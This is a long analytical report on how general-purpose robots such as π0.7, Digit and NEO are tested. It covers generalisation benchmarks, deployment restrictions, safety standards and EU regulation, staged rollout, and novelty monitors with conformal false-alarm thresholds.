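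One of those combinations was folding a shirt with a pair of larger, heavier arms, for which the developers had collected no laundry data. π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time. Ten experienced human operators, who had also never folded shirts with those arms, succeeded 80.6% of the time by remote control.

A fall from above 90% to between 60% and 80% is fairly gradual and supports the case for sampling. However, the developers concede that they can't be certain which tasks were new, because their dataset contains so many scenes and behaviours that it may include related skills. If some of the "unseen" tasks were similar to ones in the training data, success on truly new tasks could be lower. The developers also chose the tasks and tested their own model, so an independent test would be more convincing.

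### The same objects in different words

A change of wording produced a much sharper fall. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) reports physical trials of π0.5 and two other systems, with five attempts at each task. Four tasks named an object, four described it by a fact, and four required a comparison, such as finding the smallest object.

| Kind of request | π0.5 | TiPToP | Pigey |
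|---|---|---|---|
| Object named plainly | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Object identified by general knowledge | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Object identified by comparison | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

An aubergine, a doll and a computer mouse appeared in both of the first two groups. π0.5 succeeded with them in 14 of 15 trials when the request named them. It failed all 15 times when the request called for a ratatouille ingredient, something a child sleeps with or something that controls a cursor. The other systems could do these tasks, so the objects weren't impossible to handle. Pigey's perfect score should be treated with some caution because Pigey is the paper's own system, but the failure of π0.5 is far too large to be due to chance.

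This kind of collapse makes coverage figures misleading, because a tester could easily have classed "pick up the doll" and "pick up what a child sleeps with" as one type of episode, run only the plain version, and recorded the type as covered.

π0.7 is better at this. Its developers found that it and its predecessors could all follow plain requests such as "pick up the spoon", but that it did much better when they asked for the object they would use to eat soup. They also gave it instructions that contradicted habits in the training data, such as putting rubbish in the container for dirty dishes and the dishes in the bin. Earlier models struggled with these, and π0.7 improved on them considerably. To move food from a microwave to a fridge, the reverse of what the data contained, it relied on generated pictures of the intended result.

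So a policy's weakness with wording can shrink in the next version. That helps customers, but the maker has to test again after an update because the new version could also lose abilities, and the earlier passes came from a different policy.

According to the developers, π0.7 could not do a long, unfamiliar job, such as cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, from a single request. A person had to coach it through smaller steps, such as picking up the potato and opening the fryer. The developers could later train another policy on the coach's instructions, after which the robot did the job without help. A customer therefore can't use the range of 60% to 80% for new tasks to predict how the robot will handle a single request for a long new chore.

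### Thousands of tasks in everyday places

Independent groups have begun to test policies at many sites at once. According to *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), RoboArena (2025) collected 612 comparisons at seven academic institutions using one type of robot arm. Evaluators chose their own tasks and ran two policies one after the other in the same scene, without knowing which was which. Blinding keeps evaluators from favouring a developer, and pairing exposes both policies to the same difficulties. The resulting ranking matched an exhaustive reference ranking more closely than rankings from conventional single-site tests did.

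Nguyen and colleagues extended this design to more robots and places. Between 17 September and 28 October 2026, their evaluators ran 5,699 blinded comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices, libraries, food courts and factories. For each comparison, the evaluator made up a different task from whatever was available. The eight systems were π0.5, four other vision-language-action models and three general AI models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

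None of the eight systems succeeded more than 13% of the time in any of six task categories, such as stacking or opening and closing things. Across all systems, the success rate was 30.7% on tasks that evaluators rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty and 0.4% on tasks they rated 9 or 10. Evaluators recorded these ratings alongside the results, so watching a robot fail may have made some tasks seem harder.

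This apparent steady decline doesn't show whether individual robots fail gradually or suddenly. The average would still fall smoothly with difficulty if every task were certain either to succeed or to fail, and harder tasks were more often certain to fail. Each system attempted a given task only once in these comparisons, so the data can't distinguish such all-or-nothing outcomes from a gradual loss of reliability.

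In a separate set of trials, the team trained some of the same policies on 100 demonstrations of each task, recorded at the test site, and then ran 25 trials per task. π0.5 averaged 84% success over five tasks with a Franka arm and 93.6% over five with a two-armed robot, ranking first on both. On made-up tasks, it had ranked last of the five vision-language-action models on the Franka and fourth on the two-armed robot. The two sets of trials used different tasks and different starting versions of the policies, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole difference. Still, a maker that advertised the 93.6% would give customers a poor idea of how well the robot handles requests they invent themselves.

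Success rates varied even among practised tasks. With the same Franka arm, LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer in all 25 trials but never put a marker in a holder. MolmoAct2 never opened the drawer but succeeded with the marker 22 times. A tester who treated both tasks as simple tabletop jobs and tried only one would have badly misjudged either policy. On a humanoid robot, no policy completed any of the five tasks.

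The best evidence for sampling comes from comparing results across sites. Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly split the sites into two random halves and ranked the policies separately in each. For the Franka and the two-armed robot, the two halves ranked about 85% of pairs of policies in the same order. For a cheaper single arm, the SO-101, agreement was 59%, not much better than the 50% expected by chance. On two of the three robots, some sites could therefore substitute for others in judging which policy is better. But a customer can't infer a failure rate from a stable ranking, because one policy can beat another almost everywhere while both usually fail.

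### Repeating the same scenario

Testers can separate reliable failures from occasional ones by running exactly the same scenario many times, which is practical mainly in simulation. Pasch, Wiest and colleagues did this in *ROBOVAST* (2026) with a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot using conventional navigation software. Their tool builds scenarios from separate parts. It can generate a floor plan, choose a route through it and place obstacles along the route. It can also add noise to the robot's distance sensor or drop some of its messages.

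The team generated 5,480 configurations across five indoor maps and aimed to run each 20 times. The runs totaled more than 1,800 hours of simulated driving and took a large computing cluster about seven hours.

| Test set | Configurations | Main variations | Success | Share of failures in configurations that always failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 1,816 | Routes and a planning setting | 98% | 35% |
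| Robustness | 1,792 | Sensor noise, lost messages, repeated routes | 83% | 33% |
| Safety | 1,872 | Fixed and moving obstacles, sensor faults | 61% | 94% |

The reported outcomes add up to about 89,700 runs, whereas 20 runs per configuration would have given 109,600. Pasch and colleagues excluded runs that failed at startup, which may explain the difference.

Nearly all the safety failures were in configurations that failed every time, mostly with many obstacles or a moving one. A single run of one of these configurations is enough to expose the failure. In the robustness set, two-thirds of the failures were in configurations that also succeeded at least once, so a tester who ran each of those only once could have recorded a pass. Even twenty runs give an interval of up to about 22 percentage points either side of the measured rate. Pasch and colleagues consider that enough to distinguish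 configurations that succeed at most 20% of the time from those that succeed at least 80% of the time.

The failures were also concentrated at corners, in doorways and near walls, and were rare in open areas and straight corridors. A sharp change in success is less of a problem when engineers know where it occurs, because they can test many doorways instead of every possible route. This supports grouping situations by a few physical features, at least for a robot that only drives from one place to another. The π0.5 results are less encouraging because nothing about the doll or the table indicated where the robot would start to fail.

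Pasch and colleagues define coverage as a share of the valid scenarios that their chosen variations allow. As with an ODD, the figure therefore excludes anything the engineers forgot to vary, such as glass doors.

### Scenarios with no task list

The trials so far gave the robot a particular task. *RobotAgentBench* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) instead gave it information about the user and the situation, and the robot had to work out what needed doing. The tests took place in a simulated reconstruction of a real home, rearranged into 50 layouts. A two-armed mobile robot, the AgiBot G1, had to prepare dinner, host guests, get things ready for someone leaving the house or tidy a room.

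Each system attempted 30 versions of each scenario, with random changes to the layout, lighting, clutter and starting positions. Scores out of 100 measure progress through the required steps. The table compares these scores with those on separate household tasks for which the robot received explicit instructions. Codex, a coding agent, ran on GPT-6 Astra in these tests.

| System | Explicit instructions | Open-ended scenarios |
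|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 13.1 | 1.1 |
| InternVLA-A1.5 | 11.3 | 1.0 |
| OpenWAM-Alpha | 13.4 | 2.0 |
| Codex, writing control code | 32.4 | 8.4 |
| Codex with InternVLA-A1.5 | 42.5 | 15.4 |

The last two rows show how much a general AI model can add. In both, Codex could explore the home, choose tasks and write code to move the robot. In the final row, it could also use InternVLA-A1.5 for physical skills such as completing a grasp, and this combination had the best open-ended score of any system in the study. OpenWAM-Alpha had the best score among policies working alone.

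The systems also failed in different ways. InternVLA-A1.5 spent 88% of its time in the open-ended scenarios making no useful progress and often never started a task. The coding agents usually found something sensible to do, but could then retry one part of it until time ran out. A robot that can't choose a task needs different improvements from one that can't finish a grasp, even if both score close to zero.

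Good results with explicit instructions don't guarantee good results without them. But the open-ended scenarios also involve different combinations of tasks, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline comes from removing the task list. A similar problem affects the benchmark's robustness test, in which a person might move a coffee machine while the robot is pouring beans into it. InternVLA-A1.5 scored 44.2 on that test and 11.3 on the ordinary tasks. Interruptions presumably don't help robots, so the ordinary tasks must have been harder for it on average. Measuring the effect of an interruption would require running the same task with and without it.

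Mao and colleagues also compared simulation with a physical robot on a matched subset of tasks and scenarios. Codex averaged 34.2 across the five task-level tests in simulation and 31.9 in the real home. In the open-ended scenarios, its score fell from 8.7 in simulation to 6.0 in the home. The rankings were broadly similar, although InternVLA-A1.5 and OpenWAM-Alpha swapped places in the open-ended scenarios. This suggests that simulated trials can be a useful guide, but the physical tests took place in the home that the simulation copied, so the comparison was about as favourable to simulation as possible.

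### Chosen variations, few trials and missing harms

Experimenters decide what to vary in all of these studies. Even at the 124 sites, where evaluators had the most freedom, the protocol called for a feasible task. Customers may ask for something the robot can't or shouldn't do, and nobody in these trials handed the robot a cloth soaked in bleach, for example. Black and colleagues also removed some cancelled trials, for reasons including robot failures and lack of time. This is reasonable when comparing policies, but a customer is still affected when a robot breaks down halfway through a job.

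There are also too few trials to reliably detect rare events. The 5,699 paired comparisons amount to 11,398 attempts. If a robot seriously injured someone once in every 100,000 tasks, there would be only about an 11% chance of seeing at least one such injury in that many attempts. Simulation can supply far more runs, but they include only hazards that somebody has put into the simulator.

Most of the trials also measure whether a robot finished its task, which can be different from whether it caused harm. In one of Black and colleagues' tests with unfamiliar objects, the robot had to put items such as a pill bottle and a lighter in a kitchen drawer. It succeeded if it put the right item in the drawer, whether or not a child could open the drawer. In the dishes task, the robot lost no points for breaking something.

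Pasch and colleagues came closer to measuring danger by recording a safety failure whenever the robot got too near an obstacle. Nguyen and colleagues let evaluators stop runs that might damage the robot or its surroundings. They ended one policy's trials on a drawer task after a single attempt and another's on a microwave task after nine, then scored the remaining trials as zero, the same score a robot would have received for sitting still.

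## Restricting where robots work and what they may do

A maker can keep its robot out of many untested situations by restricting where it works and what it does. If the robot only moves plastic bins inside a fenced area, testers don't need to check how it handles bleach. They can list the conditions it will meet, choose a range for each and calculate coverage, much as they do for a robotaxi. But restrictions make the robot less general, and too many of them leave customers little reason to buy it.

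Most of the evidence here comes from product announcements, makers' essays and the published scopes of standards. It is good evidence of what a maker intends to sell, but not of how well the restrictions hold in use.

### Limits on place, tasks and contact

Restricting where a robot works controls what it encounters. A maker can fence off an area, approve sites one at a time or let an owner mark some rooms as off-limits. These restrictions work best where one organisation runs the site and can keep it the same from week to week.

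A limit on tasks controls what the robot tries to do. If the maker lists the permitted jobs, testers have a defined set of tasks, however much the rooms vary. If the maker lists only forbidden jobs, the robot may still attempt every other task, just as a broad condition in an ODD includes whatever the maker hasn't excluded.

A limit on contact makes the robot light, slow, soft or weak enough that its worst bump is tolerable anywhere, so the maker doesn't have to predict where or why a bump will happen. If the whole robot walks into somebody's chest, and we treat the chest as a spring, the peak force is roughly *F = v*√(*μk*), where *v* is the robot's speed and *k* is the stiffness of the chest and any padding. Here *μ = mM/(m + M)* combines the robot's mass *m* with the mass *M* of the part of the person pushed back.

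The table uses illustrative values of 40 kg for *M*, 25,000 newtons per metre for *k* and 280 newtons for the highest tolerable force. It gives the highest safe speed for robots of 30 kg and 129 kg, the reported weights of 1X's NEO and Agility's Digit 5.

| Situation | 30 kg robot | 129 kg robot |
|---|---|---|
| Hard body, person free to move back | 0.43 m/s | 0.32 m/s |
| Padding that halves the stiffness | 0.60 m/s | 0.45 m/s |
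| Hard body, person against a wall | 0.32 m/s | 0.16 m/s |

All of these are well below walking speed. Low weight helps less than one might expect when the person can move back, and a padded heavy robot can go slightly faster than an unpadded light one. Weight matters much more when the person has a wall behind them or the robot falls over. If each robot's centre of mass is at half its height, toppling releases about 250 joules for NEO and 1,150 for Digit 5. A maker can easily reduce walking speed in software but has much less control over a fall.

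### Digit moves bins behind a barrier

Agility Robotics' *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* (2026) describes Digit as general-purpose, but customers have mostly used it for one narrow job. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the previous model, Digit 4, was known for stacking plastic bins. Its customers include a car-parts maker, a logistics company and a Toyota factory in Canada.

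Every Digit robot deployed so far has worked behind physical barriers, according to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, an undated essay published before the Digit 5 launch. An early version had only a remote emergency stop. Engineers then added a safety controller outside the robot, but the robot fell over if the controller lost communication, which created a new danger. They later added an onboard safety computer that can take over from the main software and bring Digit to a controlled stop before the power goes off. Agility still didn't consider this enough to guarantee the safety of people nearby, so it kept the barriers.

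A barrier keeps the number of test cases manageable. Suppose a site uses four kinds of bin, five load weights, six pick-up heights and six put-down heights. That makes 720 combinations, few enough to run each one several times on a real robot. Workers don't add any cases as long as they stay outside the barrier. But the barriers described in *Meet your robotic coworker*, McKinsey's interview with Agility, are about waist high, so someone could lean over one to retrieve a dropped bin. Keeping people out therefore also depends on training and site rules, which a factory can enforce.

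Barriers take up a lot of floor space. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, told Claims Journal that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs its own 10-by-20 enclosure. If he meant feet, the enclosures would take up 30,000 square feet, or about 2,800 square metres. The problem is real, although Diez was promoting a robot designed to work without barriers.

Agility calls the new arrangement for its Digit 5 robot "cooperative safety", meaning that people and robots share a space at a safe distance without a barrier. techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage* says that the robot watches for people and can go round them, stop or sit down, and that a separate safety controller triggers these responses if somebody gets too close. The robot also gives visual and audio cues about what it is going to do.

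The required distance can be large. Suppose a worker walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s while it walks towards her at 1 m/s. If the robot takes half a second to detect her and another second to slow steadily to a halt, the gap shrinks by 3.4 metres before the robot stops. A robot about 1.8 metres tall can also fall on someone 1.8 metres away. To keep her out of reach, it would have to detect her from more than five metres away, which could be difficult around the end of a shelf. Claims Journal notes that legged robots are less predictable near people than wheeled ones and pose a bigger safety risk.

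Digit 5 would also do more jobs, such as loading machines, sorting parts and inspecting items. It has interchangeable grippers, can reach 2.2 metres instead of about 1.7, and can repeatedly lift 22.7 kg. Agility would therefore be changing the robot's body while also loosening the limits on where it works and what it does. Tests of the old robot would still help testers choose scenarios, but many of its passes wouldn't show that Digit 5 would pass too.

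There is little evidence from use for any of this yet. Agility had built about ten Digit 5 robots by November 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), and two new warehouse sites due to open in early 2027 will still use Digit 4. techAU reports that selected customers should get Digit 5 in the first half of 2027, with general sales by the end of that year. In the McKinsey interview, Agility says it has solved the problem of working safely near people. Its design may be good, but the claim hasn't yet been tested with warehouse workers.

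### NEO goes into homes with a soft body

The US company 1X sells NEO for homes, where it can't put up barriers or train everyone who walks in. It relies mainly on limiting the harm from contact. *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech article from Smartmania, reports that NEO weighs 30 kg and has a soft body in a knitted suit, intended to make contact with people safer. 1X's product page confirms the soft suit. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2025) adds that the robot moves slowly.

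NEO is strong for its weight. It can carry 25 kg and lift 70 kg, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*, and its synthetic tendons limit the force it can exert by accident. Holding up 70 kg takes about 690 newtons, well over the 280 newtons in the example above. A fixed cap at 280 newtons would stop the robot from lifting more than about 29 kg. A robot strong enough to lift 70 kg can't also be weak enough to push anyone safely at full force, so NEO's safety must partly depend on yielding when it hits a person but not when it lifts a box. Holding a hard or hot object also removes much of the benefit of its soft body.

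The owner decides where 1X's NEO robot may go. The Robot Report says 1X has promised "no go" zones, parts of the home that the robot will never enter. Smartmania points out that NEO can't clean a bathroom the owner has put off limits.

The limits on tasks are looser. 1X told The Robot Report that from the first day NEO would open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off lights at night. For a chore NEO hasn't learned, the owner can schedule a session in which a 1X employee controls the robot remotely. Smartmania says the owner must also approve the employee's access by voice or phone, and lights on the robot's head change colour during the session. The employee sees through two wide-angle cameras at about adult eye level.

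Smartmania also reports that 1X will block all cooking at first. This is less certain than the other terms because 1X's release on the start of production doesn't mention it. If the report is right, the block would remove some serious hazards, such as hot oil, but NEO could still handle hot things. The robot steams and irons a shirt in 1X's demonstration videos, according to the same article.

Remote operators handle some of the tasks that are unfamiliar to the policy. An operator might also notice that the blanket is about to go on a heater, if the heater is in view. But sessions are by appointment, so there may be nobody watching while the robot works alone. The policy's share of the work can also grow, because NEO learns from the sessions and should need less help with similar jobs next time. 1X has also developed a model meant to attempt tasks that previously required an operator. With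 each such change, the policy takes on work that testers may not have seen it do.

1X (2026) announced on 30 April that its California factory had started full-scale production of NEO. The first robots were going to its research lab and to "Internal Home Testing", and the company planned to ship to customers during 2026. Smartmania says that employees took robots home first, and heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* expected the first private deliveries by the end of the year. Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) describes NEO only as on sale, although its headline says that humanoids have finally reached people's flats. None of these accounts confirms a delivery to a paying customer. NEO's terms are therefore mostly promises about a product that few people outside the company have had at home.

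### What the standards and the law require

Robot makers already have to think about boundaries, though not in terms of ODDs. Under ISO 12100, the general standard on machinery risk assessment, designers begin by setting a machine's limits, including its uses and the space it needs. They then consider its intended use, meaning what the instructions say it is for, and its reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning other uses that people can be expected to try, such as standing on a stool made for sitting.

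Four sets of rules matter most for Digit and NEO.

| Rules | Robots covered | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots | Current edition from 2025 |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots | Published in 2014 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that need active control to balance | Committee draft, with publication aimed at May 2028 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machinery sold in the EU, with some exceptions | Applies from 20 January 2027 |

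ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the first part of ISO 10218, excludes consumer products and service robots in places open to the public. It treats the robot as an incomplete machine. An integrator has to install it at a particular site, connect it to other equipment and assess the resulting application, which the standard's second part covers. This helps with testing because the integrator can examine each factory and set limits for the robot there, so the maker doesn't need to know every factory. Homes normally have no integrator, so the maker has to anticipate everything the robot might encounter there.

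Digit doesn't fit ISO 10218 well because it walks. ISO proposed a new standard, ISO 25785-1, because ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of mobility, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial environments. The new standard concerns robots that could become unstable without power. Cutting their power, the usual emergency measure, can itself cause harm.

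ISO's draft *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It addresses hazards during intended use and specified kinds of reasonably foreseeable misuse, but excludes inherently dangerous loads, such as acids and molten metal. A second part will cover installation at particular sites. The committee has thus narrowed the problem even for controlled workplaces, in ways that would not work in a kitchen, where a robot may encounter bleach. Agility is helping to write the standard, which gives the committee practical experience and the company some influence over the rules it will have to follow.

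For robots in homes, the draft refers makers to standards such as ISO 13482. ISO has been working on a revision that would extend the 2014 edition to service robots more generally. The 2014 edition already covers robots that touch people, so it suits NEO's soft body fairly well. Foreseeable misuse is harder to address. If a robot accepts any sentence as an instruction, its maker can foresee that people will ask it for nearly anything, including cooking. The maker could list cooking as misuse in the manual but would still have to deal with the risk.

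The EU Machinery Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2023/1230) comes closest to requiring an ODD. Manufacturers must assess risks within the machine's limits, including its intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. If a machine has "self-evolving" behaviour and can operate with varying levels of autonomy, its control system must also not make it act outside its defined task and movement space, so the manufacturer has to define both. Lawyers could dispute whether a policy counts as self-evolving if it learns only before an update and not while the robot works. A manufacturer could also define the task as "household chores" and the space as "the home", which would give testers almost nothing to measure against.

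The regulation may not apply to NEO. It excludes household appliances covered by the EU's separate laws on electrical and radio equipment, and a home robot with wireless connections might count as one. Digit 5 is a clearer case. techAU reports that Agility expects it to carry a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* lists a planned European version of ISO 25785-1, with work starting in January 2026. If the committee keeps to its target date, the regulation will have applied for more than a year before the standard for these robots is ready. Until then, makers will have to rely on their own risk assessments and on standards written for other machines.

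None of the four requires a document called an ODD or a figure for test coverage. The published scope of ISO 25785-1 mentions neither, although its text could still change. A maker can comply with every applicable rule without reporting what share of any set of cases its tests covered. This isn't necessarily a flaw, because a maker could easily meet a required figure by choosing a convenient set of cases, and a careful risk assessment is probably worth more. But a customer shouldn't read a certificate as a statement about coverage.

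### Rewording requests and rearranging rooms

Restrictions restore a defined set of situations to measure tests against. They work well for Digit 4 because somebody controls the site, the job and the people. If the factory wants to move a press into Digit's path, for example, the manager can insist on a new risk assessment first. Sceptics' objections about coverage assume open-ended tasks and places, so they don't apply here. However, Digit 4 isn't really a general-purpose robot in that setting, and a company that needs only the bins moved could also compare it with a conveyor belt.

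The same restrictions are weaker in a home. An owner can keep the robot out of the bathroom, but the robot may still encounter bleach that the family has moved to the kitchen, or a visiting toddler. Households change all the time without anyone telling the manufacturer, and the limits an owner set in January may not make sense by June.

A ban on a task can fail when a request for that task is worded in an unexpected way. The π0.5 policy picked up a doll reliably when the request named it and never when the request described it as something a child sleeps with. A program that blocks cooking could recognise "cook some pasta" but let through "warm the baby's bottle" or "turn the front ring to three". Most users who made such requests would be talking normally, not trying to get round the rule.

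Even a good filter can miss many requests across a large fleet. Suppose 10,000 robots, the number 1X says its factory can make in a year, each receive one cooking request a week. A filter that catches 99% of these requests would miss 100 a week. Not all of those would end badly, since the robot may be unable to do the job anyway. But testers would have to show that the filter catches 99% of the ways customers phrase their requests, which is again an open-ended set.

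A maker can avoid some of the difficulty by blocking actions instead of words. For example, it could program the robot never to touch the controls of a hob, whatever anyone asks. Engineers can test this with a large collection of hobs, and the result doesn't depend on how a request is phrased. The robot still has to recognise an unfamiliar hob, though, and the block doesn't protect against a pan someone else has already heated. The block also prevents useful actions, such as turning off a ring the owner left on.

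A list of permitted tasks is a stronger restriction than either. If NEO would only fetch items, open doors and switch lights, testers could concentrate on those three jobs. But "fetch" includes fetching a knife for a child, so even a short list needs limits on objects and people. 1X's customers are also paying $20,000 for a robot that does more than three jobs. The company tries to keep NEO general while restricting what its policy does alone by offering an operator for anything unfamiliar. This could work reasonably well if NEO reliably detects the jobs it shouldn't try, an ability that developers of novelty monitors are trying to measure.

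Limits on contact are the most robust of the three in a home, because they don't depend on what the owner says or which room the robot is in. Engineers can test them with a dummy and a force sensor. In a light robot, these limits could make most bumps and many falls tolerable.

Soft bodies do not prevent harms that need hardly any force, such as a fire from a blanket left on a heater. A maker that presents a soft body as its main safety feature has dealt with only one group of injuries and should say what it does about the rest.

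### Widening the boundary in stages

Makers can start a general-purpose robot under tight limits and relax them as evidence accumulates. Agility describes such a plan in *Built for the Real World*. The company started in manufacturing and logistics, where it could make and check assumptions about the people and the space. It wants to move next to controlled areas with trained staff, such as the back rooms of hospitals and shops, then to places where robots meet the public, and eventually to homes. It says that proving safety will require more evidence along the way.

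Agility gives no figures for how much evidence each step needs. A demanding but realistic set of requirements might look like this.

| Stage | What is new | Evidence to have before starting |
|---|---|---|
| Fenced industrial area | One job, with people kept out | Repeated tests of every combination of bins, loads and heights; tests of the barrier and the controlled stop |
| Shared industrial floor | Trained workers nearby | Measured rate of missed people, across clothing, postures and lighting; stopping distances with a full load; tests of falls |
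| Back rooms of shops and hospitals | More kinds of object and layout | Trials at randomly chosen sites that developers didn't use in training; a log of how often new situations turn up |
| Public areas | Children, and adults who don't know the robot | Tests of foreseeable misuse; contact forces tolerable for the smallest people present |
| Homes | Free-form requests and no supervisor | Trials in many homes with residents' own wording; checks for harm hours after the job; results of any limits on tasks |

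If workers on a shared floor pass a robot 200 times a shift and it fails to detect one person in 10,000, it will miss somebody about once every 50 shifts. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no worse than that, testers need about 30,000 independent encounters with no misses. They can stage some of these with dummies and collect others by running the detection system on floors where a barrier still protects workers. This is a good reason to loosen the restrictions in stages, since the restricted robot can gather evidence for the next stage without putting anyone at risk.

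Stages also keep the testing manageable, provided that each one changes only a little. In the example with 720 cases, a fifth kind of bin adds 180. Removing the barrier is a much bigger change because it adds a person to every case. If that person can be in five positions, four postures and three speeds of movement, the 720 cases become 43,200. Testers could cover pairs or triples of these conditions instead of every full combination, and they could still count the cases. They can no longer do so in the last stage, when the robot takes free-form requests, so a maker can't reach that stage just by repeating for longer what it did in the warehouse.

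The main weakness in the argument that robots should reach homes through industry is that a maker could honestly pass every industrial stage and still have little evidence about what is most likely to go wrong in the first home. Digit's hours behind barriers can show that its joints last and that it rarely drops bins, but they provide no evidence about how it would behave around toddlers, because none were present. A hospital storeroom would add some relevant hazards, such as cleaning chemicals, but the people there would be trained and an employer would still set the tasks.

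1X has taken the other route, putting a light robot into homes early. Its founder argues, according to Smartmania, that the robot can't improve without data from customers' homes. Safety evidence also has to come from homes, because only they can provide a realistic record of what people ask for and leave lying about. Employees' homes are a sensible place to start, because those residents know the robot and presumably know when to switch it off. But that familiarity also makes them a poor sample of future customers, some of whom will have no idea what the robot can't do.

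A maker could combine the two routes. It could use workplaces to prove the body, the stopping system and the detection of people, while testing a light robot in volunteers' homes with a short list of permitted tasks. It could then add tasks one at a time and choose new homes at random from its waiting list rather than by convenience. This would be slow, and a company that has taken thousands of deposits has strong reasons to go faster. It would help if the maker published the requirements for each stage, including the results that would make it tighten the limits again, before collecting the evidence.

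Software updates complicate every version of this plan because each new policy needs testing again. A maker can rerun 720 cases after each update, but repeating trials in several hundred homes is impractical, so the maker would probably use a smaller set of repeat tests and watch the first updated robots closely. One of Agility's two principles for AI safety is monitoring after deployment, partly to catch conditions that nobody anticipated during development.

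## Experiments on novelty monitors and fallbacks

Restrictions can't keep every untested situation out of a home, so the robot may have to detect such situations and respond safely. A novelty monitor needs examples of normal operation, which a maker can collect, and a fallback that works when the robot departs from them. It doesn't need a list of the long tail of rare situations, and Sinha and colleagues are probably right that nobody can write one in advance. A household robot has no written ODD to check against, as a robotaxi does, so its monitor has to infer a boundary from runs that went well.

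### From a score to an alarm

While the robot works, the monitor repeatedly calculates a score and starts the fallback if the score exceeds a threshold.

The score can come from the robot's observations, meaning its camera images and joint positions. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor called FAIL-Detect that learns only from successful runs. In its best version, a network learns to convert observations from those runs into noise that follows a standard bell curve. The network converts unfamiliar observations badly, so its output tends to contain unusually large values. The score is the sum of the squares of all the output values.

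Monitors can also use the robot's planned movements. Many policies plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first part and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. Sentinel, the monitor in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024), compares the overlapping parts, on the hypothesis that large changes of plan precede failure. Some change is normal because there may be several good ways to do a task, so Sentinel samples many plans each time and compares their distributions. A robot can also fail while moving steadily, so a vision-language model separately checks whether the task is progressing. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) keeps this division between erratic behaviour and lack of progress.

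*SAFE* (2025) uses the policy's internal activations, the values its network computes when turning images into movements. A small second network, trained on successful and failed runs, converts those values into a score. Because it trains on failures, SAFE is more a failure detector than a novelty monitor, although its threshold comes from successful runs.

Both FAIL-Detect and *SAFE* set the threshold using conformal prediction, a statistical method that bases it on a chosen rate of false alarms. In one of their physical tests, Xu and colleagues had 30 successful runs of a robot folding a towel.

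1. They use 7 runs to calculate the average score *μ(t)* at each moment *t*.
2. For each of the other *n* = 23 runs, they find the largest amount by which the score *s(t)* rose above that average, and they sort the 23 amounts.
3. They choose *α*, the share of successful runs in which they will tolerate a false alarm, and take the *k*th smallest amount, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*) rounded up. Call this amount *q*.
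4. In use, the monitor raises an alarm as soon as *s(t)* > *μ(t)* + *q*.

With *α* at 5%, *k* is 22.8 rounded up to 23, so *q* is the largest of the 23 amounts. If a new successful run resembles the old ones, it is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 24 runs. Its chance of ranking highest and causing a false alarm is therefore 1 in 24, or about 4.2%.

That figure is an average over all the sets of 23 runs the engineers might have collected. Their set has a 5% chance of giving a true false-alarm rate above 12%. Some of the physical tests of FAIL-Detect had only 12 runs for the second step, so even the highest possible threshold of this kind guarantees no better than 1 false alarm in 13 successful runs, or 7.7%.

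The guarantee also covers only false alarms, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. It assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, but the monitor is meant to react when they don't.

### What the monitors detected

Xu and colleagues tested FAIL-Detect in simulation on four tasks, including placing a square nut on a peg and passing a hammer between two arms. To create unfamiliar conditions, they raised a camera by 10 cm partway through a run. They also tested it on a physical station with two Franka arms, which had to fold a red towel or stand up a fallen cup and wipe up the spill. In the unfamiliar versions, the towel to be folded was crumpled and had a blue spatula beside it, and the cleaning towel was green, while the training data had only white and grey ones.

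Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs without an alarm, was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the physical robot. These figures use the best type of score in each setting, so a maker that had to choose one in advance would probably do somewhat worse. Balanced accuracy also doesn't show how a monitor trades missed failures against false alarms, which matters to customers. A monitor that detects 57% of failures and raises false alarms on 5% of successful runs gets 76%, and so does one that detects 90% of failures with false alarms on 38% of successful runs.

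The physical tests also included unfamiliar conditions, where the conformal assumption fails. With thresholds calibrated in familiar conditions, most types of score did worse there, and in some cases nearly every run triggered an alarm. Yet the robot succeeded in 29 of 50 runs with the crumpled towel, and in 26 or 38 of 50 with the green one, depending on the policy. An alarm triggered by an unfamiliar towel colour could therefore stop a robot that was about to succeed. Xu and colleagues reasonably reply that many of these successes were slow or jerky and may have warranted an alarm. Thresholds calibrated on successful runs in the new setting worked better, but a robot newly deployed in a customer's kitchen has no such runs.

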